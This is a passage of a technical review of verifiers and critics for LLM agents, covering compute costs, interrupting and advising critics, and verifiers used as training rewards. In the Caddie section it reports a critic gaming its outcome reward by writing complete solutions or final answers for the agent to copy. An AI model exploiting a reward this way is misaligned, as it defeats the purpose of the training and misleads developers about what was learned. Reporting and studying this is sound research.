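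The verifier also relied heavily on the agent's description of the scene. A version that received no images did equally well on LangR and only 1.5 points worse on EB-ALFRED. A verifier without images cannot detect when the agent misdescribes the scene.

### The price of a check

Most comparisons between verifiers and majority voting give both the same number of solutions and ignore the cost of checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included that cost. They measured the computation for one problem as

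C = S × (1 + λV)

S is the number of solutions, V is the number of written checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. One unit is the compute needed to generate one solution. The formula assumes that the solutions and checks come from models of the same size, and it counts only generated tokens.

Generating four solutions and checking each one 32 times, with checks twice as long as solutions, takes 4 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 260 times the compute of generating one solution. Majority voting could use the same compute to choose among 260 solutions, whereas even a perfect verifier would have only four to choose from.

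The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B on 128 competition problems from MATH. One copy of the model wrote the solutions. Another copy, fine-tuned on checks by GPT-4o, judged them in the style of GenRM, the generative verifier whose large gains came at 32 checks per solution. Judged by the number of solutions alone, the verifier looked four times as efficient as voting. When the computation for the checks was included, it needed eight times as much computation as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to do 3.8% better than voting's best result.

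Voting had stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so a developer with money left over would gain nothing from more votes. The verifier becomes worthwhile only past that point. Singhi and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and tests:

| Generator and test | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | trained | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
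| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | trained | 16 times | 256 times | almost double |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | trained | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | prompted | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | prompted | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

On AIME, a harder competition than those in MATH, the verifier nearly doubled voting's success rate. On the hardest level of MATH, it improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. This makes sense because a verifier can pick out a right answer that appears only once. However, the samples were small, and a gain of a few percent on 128 problems means only a handful more solved.

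Training also helped in this setting. The fine-tuned verifier matched the success rate of the same model with only a prompt while using up to 16 times less computation. The models are now old, and Singhi and colleagues expected verification to compare more favourably as models became better at checking.

### Dividing a budget between solutions and checks

A budget of 260 units could also pay for 20 solutions with six checks each, or 52 solutions with two checks each. Too few solutions may include no correct one, and too few checks may fail to identify it. Singhi and colleagues tried up to 128 solutions and 128 checks per solution with Llama-3.1-8B, found the best division for each budget, and fitted two rules:

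best number of solutions ∝ C^0.57

best number of checks per solution ∝ C^0.39

If the budget grows 100-fold, a developer should generate about 14 times as many solutions and run about six times as many checks on each. Both numbers grow as powers of the budget, and the exponent for solutions was roughly 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for checks across the models tested. Because the right number of checks grows with the budget, GenRM's 32 checks per solution would be a poor choice on a small budget.

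### When voting is impossible or checks are cheap

Separate attempts rarely produce exactly the same code patch or long sequence of actions, so a coding agent can't use the majority voting that worked so well in these experiments. Without a verifier or tests to choose among them, extra attempts don't help. The money could instead pay for a stronger model or a longer run.

Votes for single actions can sometimes be counted, as in VEGAS, where the agent chooses from a fixed set of named actions. Singhi, Bialas and colleagues therefore compared the verifier with voting at equal numbers of model calls. Sampling 16 candidate actions and checking each five times takes 96 calls, so the vote was among 96 sampled actions. On EB-ALFRED, success rose faster with the verifier than with voting as the number of calls increased. The 96 calls can run in parallel, and a step took eight seconds instead of three.

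The total compute also falls when the verifier writes almost nothing. If a solution has 500 tokens and the verdict is a single word, λ is about 0.002, and generating four solutions and scoring each once takes 4.008 units of compute instead of 260. Generating and scoring 260 solutions would take only slightly more compute than generating 260 for a vote. The formula leaves out the compute used for reading, which matters for agents because their runs are long. But the verifier reads a run once, whereas the agent reprocesses its growing history at every step.

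Fadeeva and colleagues used such direct scorers during generation in November 2026. One model estimates whether the next reasoning step is correct, and another estimates whether the solution so far will lead to the right answer. In the simplest setting, the method accepts a proposed step with a probability equal to the product of the two scores, so a step with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 has a 54% chance of being accepted. After five rejections, the method picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. Once the solutions are finished, it takes a majority vote among them.

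This gave higher average accuracy than the baselines, which included plain voting and verifier-weighted voting, and used fewer generator tokens. But that token count leaves out the scorers' computation, and in the main experiments the scorers had 7 billion parameters while the generator had 1.5 billion.

### Equal-cost evidence from coding agents

*SWE-VERIFIER* compares the cost of selecting among whole runs with the cost of checking single actions on SWE-bench Verified, counting the tokens the agent reads as well as those it writes. For whole-run selection, the experiment reran the method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* on three attempts per task, but used each agent's own model as the judge. For single actions, a small verifier with 4 billion parameters scores the agent's first proposal and compares alternatives only when that score is low.

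| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Best of 3 runs, chosen by the agent's model | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Every action chosen by the agent's model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Selected actions, untrained small verifier | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
| Selected actions, trained small verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
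| Best of 3 runs, perfect judge | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

On MiniMax's runs, the untrained method recovered only about 6% of the headroom. This may be because MiniMax was judging its own attempts and missed the same errors it had made in them, whereas the original experiments used a separate judge and attempts by different models. On DeepSeek's runs, the untrained method recovered 21%, and the trained verifier matched it for about a quarter of the price.

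Training added only 0.3 and 0.7 points over prompting the same small model, less than the typical variation between repeated runs. It helped more clearly with choosing when to check. On MiniMax's runs, the verifier called for alternatives at 12.6% of steps before training and 3.4% after.

More checking can lower scores. On 202 tasks with especially variable results, the agent alone scored 68.5%. Adding a simpler trained version raised this to 72.3% when it checked about one step in 200, but lowered it to 67.2% when it checked every step. This version was trained on clearly different actions from several models, whereas the candidates in a real run all come from one agent and may differ only slightly.

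The cost figures favour the small verifier because they count its work as free. The method generates alternatives at few steps, but the verifier has to score the agent's first proposal at every step. The threshold for MiniMax was also chosen using those 202 tasks, which are among the 500 in the final test. DeepSeek's results are cleaner because all its runs used one fixed threshold.

Better actions could in principle offset the cost of the checks by making runs shorter. At typical prices, checking every action would break even only if runs became 42% shorter with a free verifier, or 66% shorter with the agent's own model as the verifier. The largest reductions in the experiment were 17% for MiniMax and 19% for DeepSeek.

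## Experiments that interrupt or advise an agent during its run

A critic that intervenes during a run can help an agent that is about to fail, but it can also cause failure in a run that would have succeeded, and this harm can be large. In an experiment published in February 2026, researchers trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters to predict whether an agent's latest action would lead to failure. The critic reached an AUC of 0.94 on recorded runs, but letting it interrupt live runs lowered one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark by 26 points.

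### Counting rescued and spoiled runs

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without a critic, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of the successes that intervention turns into failures. Then

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The first term counts the rescued tasks and the second the spoiled ones. Intervention helps only if p × r is larger than (1 − p) × d, which rearranges to

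p > d / (r + d)

On one set of 100 questions, the agent Qwen3-8B answered 58 correctly on its own. When a critic intervened, the agent recovered 7 of its 42 failures (r = 17%) but lost 11 of its 58 successes (d = 19%), a net loss of four correct answers. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 53% of the time on its own, and it failed 42% of the time.

The critic's accuracy affects the formula's result only through r and d, because it determines which runs get interrupted. Both rates also depend on what the agent does after an interruption.

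The researchers proposed running a pilot of about 50 tasks before turning a critic on, to measure r, the share of failures that interventions rescue, and d, the share of successes they spoil. In their pilot on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, r was 12% and d was 56%. At those rates, interventions help only if the agent fails more than 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of tasks without them. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test, the best variant gained 2.8 points.

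The pilot got the direction right, but its estimate of d is rough because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time solves only five or six tasks out of 50. Chance differences between runs also make both r and d look larger than the critic's real effects. If an agent had the same 11% chance on every task, running it again with no critic would "spoil" 89% of its successes, so some of the 56% was probably due to chance. On average, these chance differences cancel out in the net change.

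### How an accurate critic did harm

The experiment covered three agents. When the critic predicted a chance of failure above a threshold, the system either undid the agent's step or added a generic warning to reconsider. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs, using calibrated critic scores. HotPotQA contains questions that require facts from several articles, and GAIA contains research tasks.

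| Agent and benchmark | No critic | Step undone | Warning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HotPotQA | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 64.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, GAIA | 18.9% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| GLM-4.7, GAIA | 34.4% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, GAIA | 46.7% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
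| GLM-4.7, ALFWorld | 14.7% | 15.0% | not given |

The GAIA sample had only 30 tasks and could detect only changes of about 12 points or more, so MiniMax's large drop is the only clear result there. On ALFWorld, warnings from the uncalibrated critic raised Qwen3-8B by 2.8 points to 8.6%. This gain is tentative because the test, with 202 tasks, could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more. The losses on HotPotQA are much better established for MiniMax than for the other two agents.

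In all the spoiled HotPotQA runs, the agent had the right answer within its first two steps, and the critic interrupted it. On a question about which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen3-8B had the answer, Laurie Metcalf, immediately. The critic's first intervention led it to search, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent used up its 18 steps without submitting an answer. MiniMax was especially prone to this, and the share of its HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

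A better predictor would have helped only a little. The researchers also trained a critic with 14 billion parameters, but its AUC was no higher (0.927 at best), and they did not use it in live runs. They estimated that a perfect predictor, intervening only in runs that failed without help, could gain 7.7 points for Qwen (rescuing about 18% of its failures), 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Using a perfect judge to choose the better of two finished attempts would have gained 7 to 11 points.

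Qwen's success rate was 57% without interruptions, 51% when the critic chose when to interrupt, and 49% when it was interrupted just as often at random. Most of the drop therefore came from being interrupted at all. Even with the best threshold for the critic, the rate reached only 54%, still below the rate without interruptions.

### A small critic that gives advice

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had much more success with a critic that gives a coding agent feedback on its mistakes. The critic reads the run every five or ten steps and checks it for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step, choosing the wrong tool or misunderstanding the problem. It gives the evidence for each error it finds, suggests how to recover, and ends with a sentence or two of general guidance. The agent's weights stay fixed.

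Training had two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote critiques of agents' runs on 500 coding tasks, and small Qwen3 models learned to imitate the critiques. Claude's instructions were to leave commands and code changes to the agent and to report "On track" unless it saw clear evidence of a problem, because needless interventions make agents second-guess themselves.

The student imitated the teacher imperfectly. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged 67% of the teacher's critiques to be correct and specific, but only 29% of the student's. Another 53% of the student's critiques pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% pointed in the wrong direction.

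The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), aimed at this gap. The student wrote ten critiques at each point in a run, and Claude picked the best and the worst. The researchers kept a pair only if the better critique was correct and clear and the worse one failed on at least one count. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β × (A − B))

A is the log of the ratio of the better critique's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the model from the first stage. B is the same quantity for the worse critique, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start A and B are both 0, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the better critique becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

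The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified. The critics with 4 billion parameters all started from the same model.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | 4B, imitation only | 4B, both stages | 8B, imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
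| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

For each agent, the most effective trained critic raised the success rate by 5.6 to 16.0 points. The 4B critic raised success rates by 5.6 to 14.4 points, and the 16.0-point gain came from the 8B critic, which had only the first stage of training. All six of the best gains are statistically significant.

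The untrained critic is the important control because it shows the effect of adding a second model to the loop. The 4B critic trained in both stages beat it by 4 to 18 points, and the untrained critic made GPT-OSS-120B perform worse. Gandhi and colleagues found that an untrained 8B critic followed the required format only 43% of the time and invented commands in 19% of its outputs. When it flagged an error, its criticism was nearly always that the agent hadn't tested its work.

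In one Django run, an agent was trying to add a method to a file with a text-editing command that inserted another copy each time. The trained critic flagged both the repetition and the unsuitable tool, and told the agent to rewrite the file another way. The agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later. In another Django run, the critic intervened 13 times, repeatedly reporting that the agent was stuck in a loop, and the agent stopped acting on the advice.

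Some of the improvement came from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted 36% of its runs within the 150-step limit on its own and 83% with the 8B critic. After step 100, the critic's prompt also included a reminder to recommend submission when the agent had useful changes. The untrained critics had the same reminder, so the reminder can't explain the difference between trained and untrained critics. GPT-OSS-120B already submitted 95% of its runs without the critic, so the critic must have helped it in other ways. The share of its patches that edited at least one correct file rose from 57% to 76%.

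The advice can save more than it costs by shortening runs. Adding the 8B critic to Qwen3-Next-80B cut the total cost per task from $0.08 to $0.03, and adding a trained critic to GPT-OSS-20B cut it from $0.07 to $0.03.

In this experiment, prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to act as the critic worked far better than using the trained 8B critic it had taught. With Opus as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the issues and Qwen3-Next-80B solved 38.2%, a gain of about 18 points each. Each task cost $0.17 to $0.27, five to six times as much as with the 8B critic.

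When Gandhi and colleagues allowed Claude to give detailed instructions, the two success rates rose further, to 40.6% and 48.0%. But in 23 of the 50 tasks they inspected, more than 30% of the lines in the agent's patch were copied from Claude's advice. With the high-level prompt, this happened once. A strong critic allowed to write code does part of the task itself, which is useful to a customer but makes the experiment a poor test of advice. The 8B student solved three to six fewer tasks out of 500 when it learned from detailed critiques than when it learned from high-level ones.

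### Rewarding advice when the agent succeeds

Claude's critiques are only a proxy for useful advice. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, dispense with the teacher and reward a critic when the agent that receives its advice goes on to succeed. Their method is called Caddie:

1. An agent starts a task, and the system pauses it at a randomly chosen step.
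2. The critic writes 16 different critiques of the run so far, each with an analysis and advice for the next steps.
3. The system makes 16 copies of the paused run, adds one critique to each, and lets the agent finish.
4. Each critique gets a reward of 1 if its copy succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the algorithm compares the rewards within the group as GRPO does.

The algorithm discards any group in which all 16 copies succeed or all fail, and only the critic's weights change.

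All the copies start from the same moment, so the differences in reward come from the advice and from luck in the agent's continuation. Running five continuations per critique instead of one made training a little steadier but gave similar final results.

In the main tests, the agent can call a tool to ask for advice up to three times per run. The table compares the trained critic with prompted critics. MuSiQue questions require two to four linked facts, which the agent finds by searching.

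| Agent and task | No critic | Prompted Qwen3-4B critic | Prompted Kimi K3 critic | Trained Qwen3-4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue with supplied passages | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue with Wikipedia search | 10.4% | 16.1% | 19.2% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 23.8% | 20.2% | 30.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, supplied passages | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
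| Kimi K3, supplied passages | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

The prompted Qwen3-4B critic is the trained critic before its training, and both worked under the same rules, so the trained critic's lead comes from training. Unlike in the Claude comparison, the small trained critic also beat a much stronger prompted one. The critic in the last two rows had trained only with Qwen3-4B as the agent, yet it helped both larger agents, while the prompted critics made them worse.

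The test conditions may have favored the trained critic, however. Agents had a context limit of 8,192 tokens, and an answer counted only if it matched a reference after minor clean-up. Kimi K3 did worse than a 27-billion-parameter model under these rules. A critic trained on outcomes can learn when to stop searching and what form of answer the grader accepts, but a prompted critic has had no chance to learn either.

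Critics trained on MuSiQue helped less on other kinds of tasks. On simulated customer service for a shop, one such critic raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 50.3% to 58.1%. For an airline, the score went from 74.4% to 78.1%, a difference of less than one task out of 20. On DeepDive, a set of hard web-search questions, one MuSiQue critic lowered the same agent's score from 48.8% to 44.5% and another raised it to 49.8%.

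The method also allows the critic to solve the task itself instead of advising the agent. When Polezhaev and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems that needed no tools, the critic began to write complete solutions for the agent to copy. The reward encourages this, since an agent that copies a correct solution always succeeds. Even on DeepDive, some of the advice was the final answer with an instruction to return it.

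Training is also expensive and requires restoring the environment to the same state for each copy. This is easy with a fixed set of documents. It is harder with a coding agent, which may have changed files and started programs, and impossible if an agent has already emailed a customer.

### Advice after a failed attempt

*ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward, but its critic writes feedback only after an attempt has failed. The agent then tries the task again from the beginning. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the new attempt succeeds. Otherwise its reward is the change in the agent's score, which can be nonzero only on tasks that give partial credit.

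This arrangement cannot spoil a success, so d is 0 and the change in success is p × r, but the system must be able to tell that the attempt failed. A benchmark's grader provides this information. In practice, a developer would need tests or a reliable verifier, as well as a task that the agent can safely restart.

The same model plays both roles and learns from both. To help it succeed later without a critic, Lin and colleagues remove the critique from the prompt of each revised attempt and train on the result with a weight for each token:

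weight = P(token | task) / P(token | task and critique)

A token with a probability of 60% after the critique but 6% without it gets a weight of 0.1, so actions that make sense only because of the critique have little influence on training. Removing this weight lowered the average score across the paper's benchmarks from 69.8% to 67.8%. The paper's main gain, 6.4 points over ordinary GRPO on agent tasks, was measured with the agent working alone. It therefore measures how well the agent learned from critiques, not how much they help during deployment.

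In a separate test of the critic's usefulness, Lin and colleagues kept the trained 8-billion-parameter agent fixed and changed the critic that advised it after a failure.

| Critic | ALFWorld | Average critique | WebShop | Average critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single attempt | 90.5% | – | 76.0% | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 95.0% | 922 tokens | 79.0% | 975 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 94.5% | 527 tokens | 80.0% | 418 tokens |
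| Trained 8B critic | 95.0% | 57 tokens | 78.5% | 94 tokens |

With the trained critic's feedback, the agent solved on a second attempt about 47% of the tasks it had failed on ALFWorld and 10% on WebShop. The trained critic did about as well as the larger prompted critics while giving far shorter feedback. The test sets appear to have 200 tasks each, so the critics would differ by at most three tasks. The table doesn't include a second attempt without a critique. In another test, agents trained with ordinary GRPO also improved somewhat when they tried again, so part of each gain comes from the extra attempt.

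### Warnings and diagnoses

The harmful critic in the February experiment gave a generic warning, while the helpful critics explained the problem. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tested this difference directly in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*. Their agent, Qwen3-4B, handled requests from a simulated user who left out details. If the user said only "I want to fly to Sydney", the agent might make up a date and try to book the flight. A small add-on trained to read the agent's internal state detected invented values and blocked any call that contained them.

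In one condition, the system told the agent only that the call was blocked because of a hallucination. In the other, the system also identified the parameter the agent had invented. Both conditions used the same detector.

| Intervention | Blocked runs that recovered | Tasks completed | Valid calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.4% | – |
| Generic block | 23.9% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| Block naming the parameter | 37.0% | 22.1% | 2.9% |

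Recovery clearly improved when the intervention named the parameter. After a generic block, the agent often guessed a new value or changed a different parameter when it should have asked the user. The runs then went differently, which is probably why the same detector blocked more valid calls in the generic condition. Task completion differed by only 1.8 points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty. On unfamiliar tools, recovery rose from 20.0% to 29.3%, but the agent completed only about 2% of tasks regardless of the intervention.

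Even the generic block raised task completion here, unlike the generic warnings on HotPotQA, possibly because it stopped a specific action with a known fault, whereas the HotPotQA critic warned when it predicted that the whole run would fail. Nobody has compared the two kinds of trigger directly.

An older experiment, in *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), compared scores with written critiques. Llama-3-8B proposed five actions at each step in an online shop, a science simulation and a crafting game. A trained verifier that only scored the actions raised the agent's average result from 12.7 to 23.6. A trained critic that wrote about each action and suggested improvements raised it to 61.4, compared with 32.3 when GPT-4o was the critic.

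The difference is too large to attribute to the form of the feedback. The critic was trained on critiques that GPT-4 wrote while seeing an expert's solution, and it often suggested the next action outright, such as picking up a thermometer before leaving the room, so it gave the agent knowledge that scores could not convey. Yang, Ye and colleagues also say that some of the critic's training tasks came from the science simulation's test set, which may have inflated part of the result.

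A longer explanation doesn't help if it is wrong. In the February experiment, the researchers also replaced the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen3-8B did better with the explanation (54.0%) than with the warning (49.7%), but still worse than with no critic. MiniMax fell further, from 36.7% with the warning to 24.7% with the explanation. Llama-3-8B also did worse with its own critiques, averaging 10.2. The experiments therefore support specific feedback from a critic that has learned something the agent lacks, but they don't show that adding an explanation is enough.

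### How often the agent already fails

Another explanation, based on the inequality, is that the agents that benefited most had more failing runs that an intervention could fix. Gandhi and colleagues' coding agents failed 78% to 97% of their tasks, while the agents on HotPotQA failed 30% to 43%.

The gains and paired-test p-values that Gandhi and colleagues report imply how many tasks changed in each direction. The next table uses the best-performing trained critic for each agent. Its last column, d / (r + d), is the failure rate at which rescued and spoiled runs would be equal in number.

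| Agent | Failure rate | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 40 of 456 | 12 of 44 | 76% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 80% | 45 of 400 | 14 of 100 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 67 of 485 | 8 of 15 | 79% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 78% | 97 of 392 | 17 of 108 | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% | 87 of 398 | 15 of 102 | 40% |
| o3-mini | 81% | 66 of 405 | 14 of 95 | 47% |

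Even with this helpful critic, each agent lost at least 14% of its successes, although some of those losses were luck. The losses mattered little because the agents had so few successes to lose. For GPT-OSS-120B, 22% of failures became successes (r) and 15% of successes became failures (d). If a critic had the same effect on an agent that failed only 20% of its tasks, the success rate would change by 0.20 × 0.22 − 0.80 × 0.15, a fall of between 7 and 8 percentage points.

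That last step is inference. A stronger agent might ignore bad advice more often, and its remaining failures might be harder to rescue. None of these experiments tested a critic on an agent near the top of SWE-bench Verified, where the best single-attempt score is 97%. At that level, even a critic that rescued every failure would lower the score if it turned more than about 3% of the successes into failures.

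A high failure rate is also not enough by itself for intervention to help. The February researchers tested their critic on a version of SWE-bench Lite in which Qwen3-8B wrote a patch in one go, without tools. The agent failed 90% of the time, but warnings changed nothing, and undoing its work lowered its success rate from 10.0% to 7.8%, a difference within the noise. The agent had no new evidence on its second try, so r was close to 0.

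A critic can also help an agent that already succeeds about half the time. Polezhaev and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B on MuSiQue by reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, at 49.7%. They then trained a critic with this agent, which raised its success rate to 63.6%. To gain 13.9 points from a failure rate of 50.3%, the critic must have rescued at least 28% of the failures, even if it never turned a success into a failure. In the February experiment, intervention guided by a perfect predictor rescued at most 18% of failures on HotPotQA. The tasks and agents differ, but the comparison suggests that better advice can lower the failure rate at which intervention starts to help.

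### Agents that can take correction

Agents respond very differently to the same critic. With uncalibrated scores, the February critic intervened 2.5 times per task on GLM-4.7 and 2.8 times on MiniMax-M2.1. When it undid the agents' steps, GLM's success rate on HotPotQA stayed at 70.3%, while MiniMax's fell from 64.0% to 38.0%. The small difference in intervention frequency can't explain a gap that large, so the agents' reactions are the most likely cause. The calibrated results are harder to compare because calibration reduced interventions by 71% on GLM but only 3% on MiniMax.

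Training an agent on successful runs can improve it but make it less responsive to advice. After such training, Llama-3-8B averaged 51.7 alone and 62.2 with the trained critic. Without the training, it scored much lower alone but almost as high with the critic, at 61.4. In the online shop, where the trained agent was already strong, the critic lowered its score slightly, from 76.1 to 74.7, and GPT-4o's critiques lowered it to 55.7.

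Yang, Ye and colleagues then trained the agent to use advice by adding examples in which it received a critique and chose a better action. After three rounds, the agent and critic together averaged 74.2, compared with 58.2 for an agent trained repeatedly on its own successful runs. Leaving the critique examples out of the first round lowered the average with the critic from 68.5 to 50.4. This is direct evidence that an agent can learn to take correction, although the agent was a small model from 2024.

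The critic may also need to be trained with the current version of the agent. On MuSiQue with supplied passages, the critic trained with the original Qwen3-4B added only 2.0 points when paired with the improved version, while the critic trained with the improved version added 13.9. With Wikipedia search, which neither the improved agent nor its new critic had trained on, the two critics added about the same (4.8 and 3.7 points).

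### The moment of intervention

Interventions in the first steps of HotPotQA did harm, which suggests waiting longer before intervening. In the February study, Qwen3-8B scored 53% when random interventions were allowed only after step 5, about the same as with the best critic setting. On ALFWorld, however, waiting removed the benefit. Late warnings left Qwen3-8B at its original 5.8%, and undoing late steps lowered it to 4.3%. Early interventions spoil easy tasks that the agent has already solved, but on hard tasks the agent may need to change its approach early to have enough time to succeed.

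Polezhaev and colleagues found that giving advice one step earlier or later can greatly change an agent's success rate. When one trained critic advised a Qwen3-4B agent after a fixed number of steps, the agent succeeded 17.8% of the time with advice at step 3 and 30.9% with advice at step 4. The same agent scored 21.6% without a critic in the main experiment, so advice at step 3 appears to have hurt it, even though the critic helped on average. The best step also differed between agents. In some airline tasks, this was because advice at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong booking, but by step 3 it had already committed to it. Other differences had no obvious explanation.

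If the agent decides when to ask for advice, developers don't have to choose a step in advance, but the agent doesn't always choose well. In one comparison limited to a single critique, Qwen3.8-27B with Wikipedia search succeeded on 25.9% of MuSiQue questions when the critique came at step 4, and on 19.1% when the agent decided when to ask for it.

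## Experiments that use a verifier as the training reward

In reinforcement learning, the verifier's scores change the agent's weights, so an error in the scores can affect the agent's behaviour on every later task, whereas a critic that interrupts a run affects only that run. Some verifiers that choose well among finished attempts are poor training rewards. The clearest example comes from SWE-RM, a verifier for coding agents that Shum and colleagues published in December 2025 and tested in both roles.

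### A verifier for whole coding runs

SWE-RM judges a whole run with a single YES or NO, and the score comes from the probabilities it gives to those two answers. If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

Shum and colleagues had two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt issues from about 170 projects, which produced more than 400,000 runs. They labeled each run using the tests that a correct fix should turn from failing to passing. They dropped every issue that no run had solved, because such issues often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. About 100,000 usable runs remained, compared with the 2,636 used to train SWE-Gym's verifier.

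With fewer than 5,000 training runs, the verifier sometimes made worse choices as the number of attempts grew, but extra attempts generally helped with more than 20,000. Increasing the training runs from 25,000 to 100,000 barely improved selection but still improved calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 training runs to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successes to failures while keeping the amount of data fixed. These are the results on 32 attempts per issue by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solves 51.6% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt:

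| Successes to failures | AUC | Calibration error | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

The ratio of failures to successes in the training data changes selection by less than two points, but the calibration error more than quadruples. Training on eight failures for every success probably makes all the scores too low for an agent that succeeds half the time. That can't fully explain the error, because training on the even mix, which is closest to Flash's success rate, still gives worse calibration than training on the 2:1 mix.

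A verifier can't score a run that exceeds its token limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the verifier could score only 12.5% of the runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Raising the limit to 256,000 let it score all of them and increased the best-of-32 result from 67.4% to 74.4%.

Choosing among several attempts, the finished SWE-RM raised Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. SWE-Gym's older verifier, choosing from the same attempts, did no better than a single attempt. SWE-RM was compared only with tests and other trained verifiers, so it is unclear whether a strong prompted judge would have done as well.

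### Adding the score to the test result

For the training experiment, the policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already learned from agent runs. It made 16 attempts at each issue, and each attempt received one of three rewards:

- 1 + score if the patch passed the tests
- score if the agent finished but the patch failed
- −0.5 + score if the agent did not finish

SWE-RM's score lies between 0 and 1, so a run that fails the tests can never get a higher reward than a run that passes, and the score only affects the ranking among runs with the same test result. This matters most when all 16 attempts fail, because the tests alone would give every attempt the same reward and the policy would learn nothing.

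With this combined reward, the policy reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% when it trained on test results alone. The difference is 15 issues out of 500. The combination also led on four other benchmarks:

| Training reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
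| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests, which suggests developers could train agents on projects without usable tests. Agents trained with SWE-RM alone made faster progress at first but weaker progress later. The verifier in the last row was trained on only 5,000 runs, all by a model from another family.

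### Equal selection, opposite training results

Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers, A and B, which improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points respectively. When used as training rewards, A produced steady improvement, while B caused a collapse.

Best-of-N uses only the top-ranked run, so if that run is correct, the order of the other 31 makes no difference. But in training, every run's score affects the update. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than verifier B's, so B ranked a failed run above a successful one in about one more pair in ten, and each such pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction. B was also poorly calibrated, giving many failed runs high scores and many successful runs low ones.

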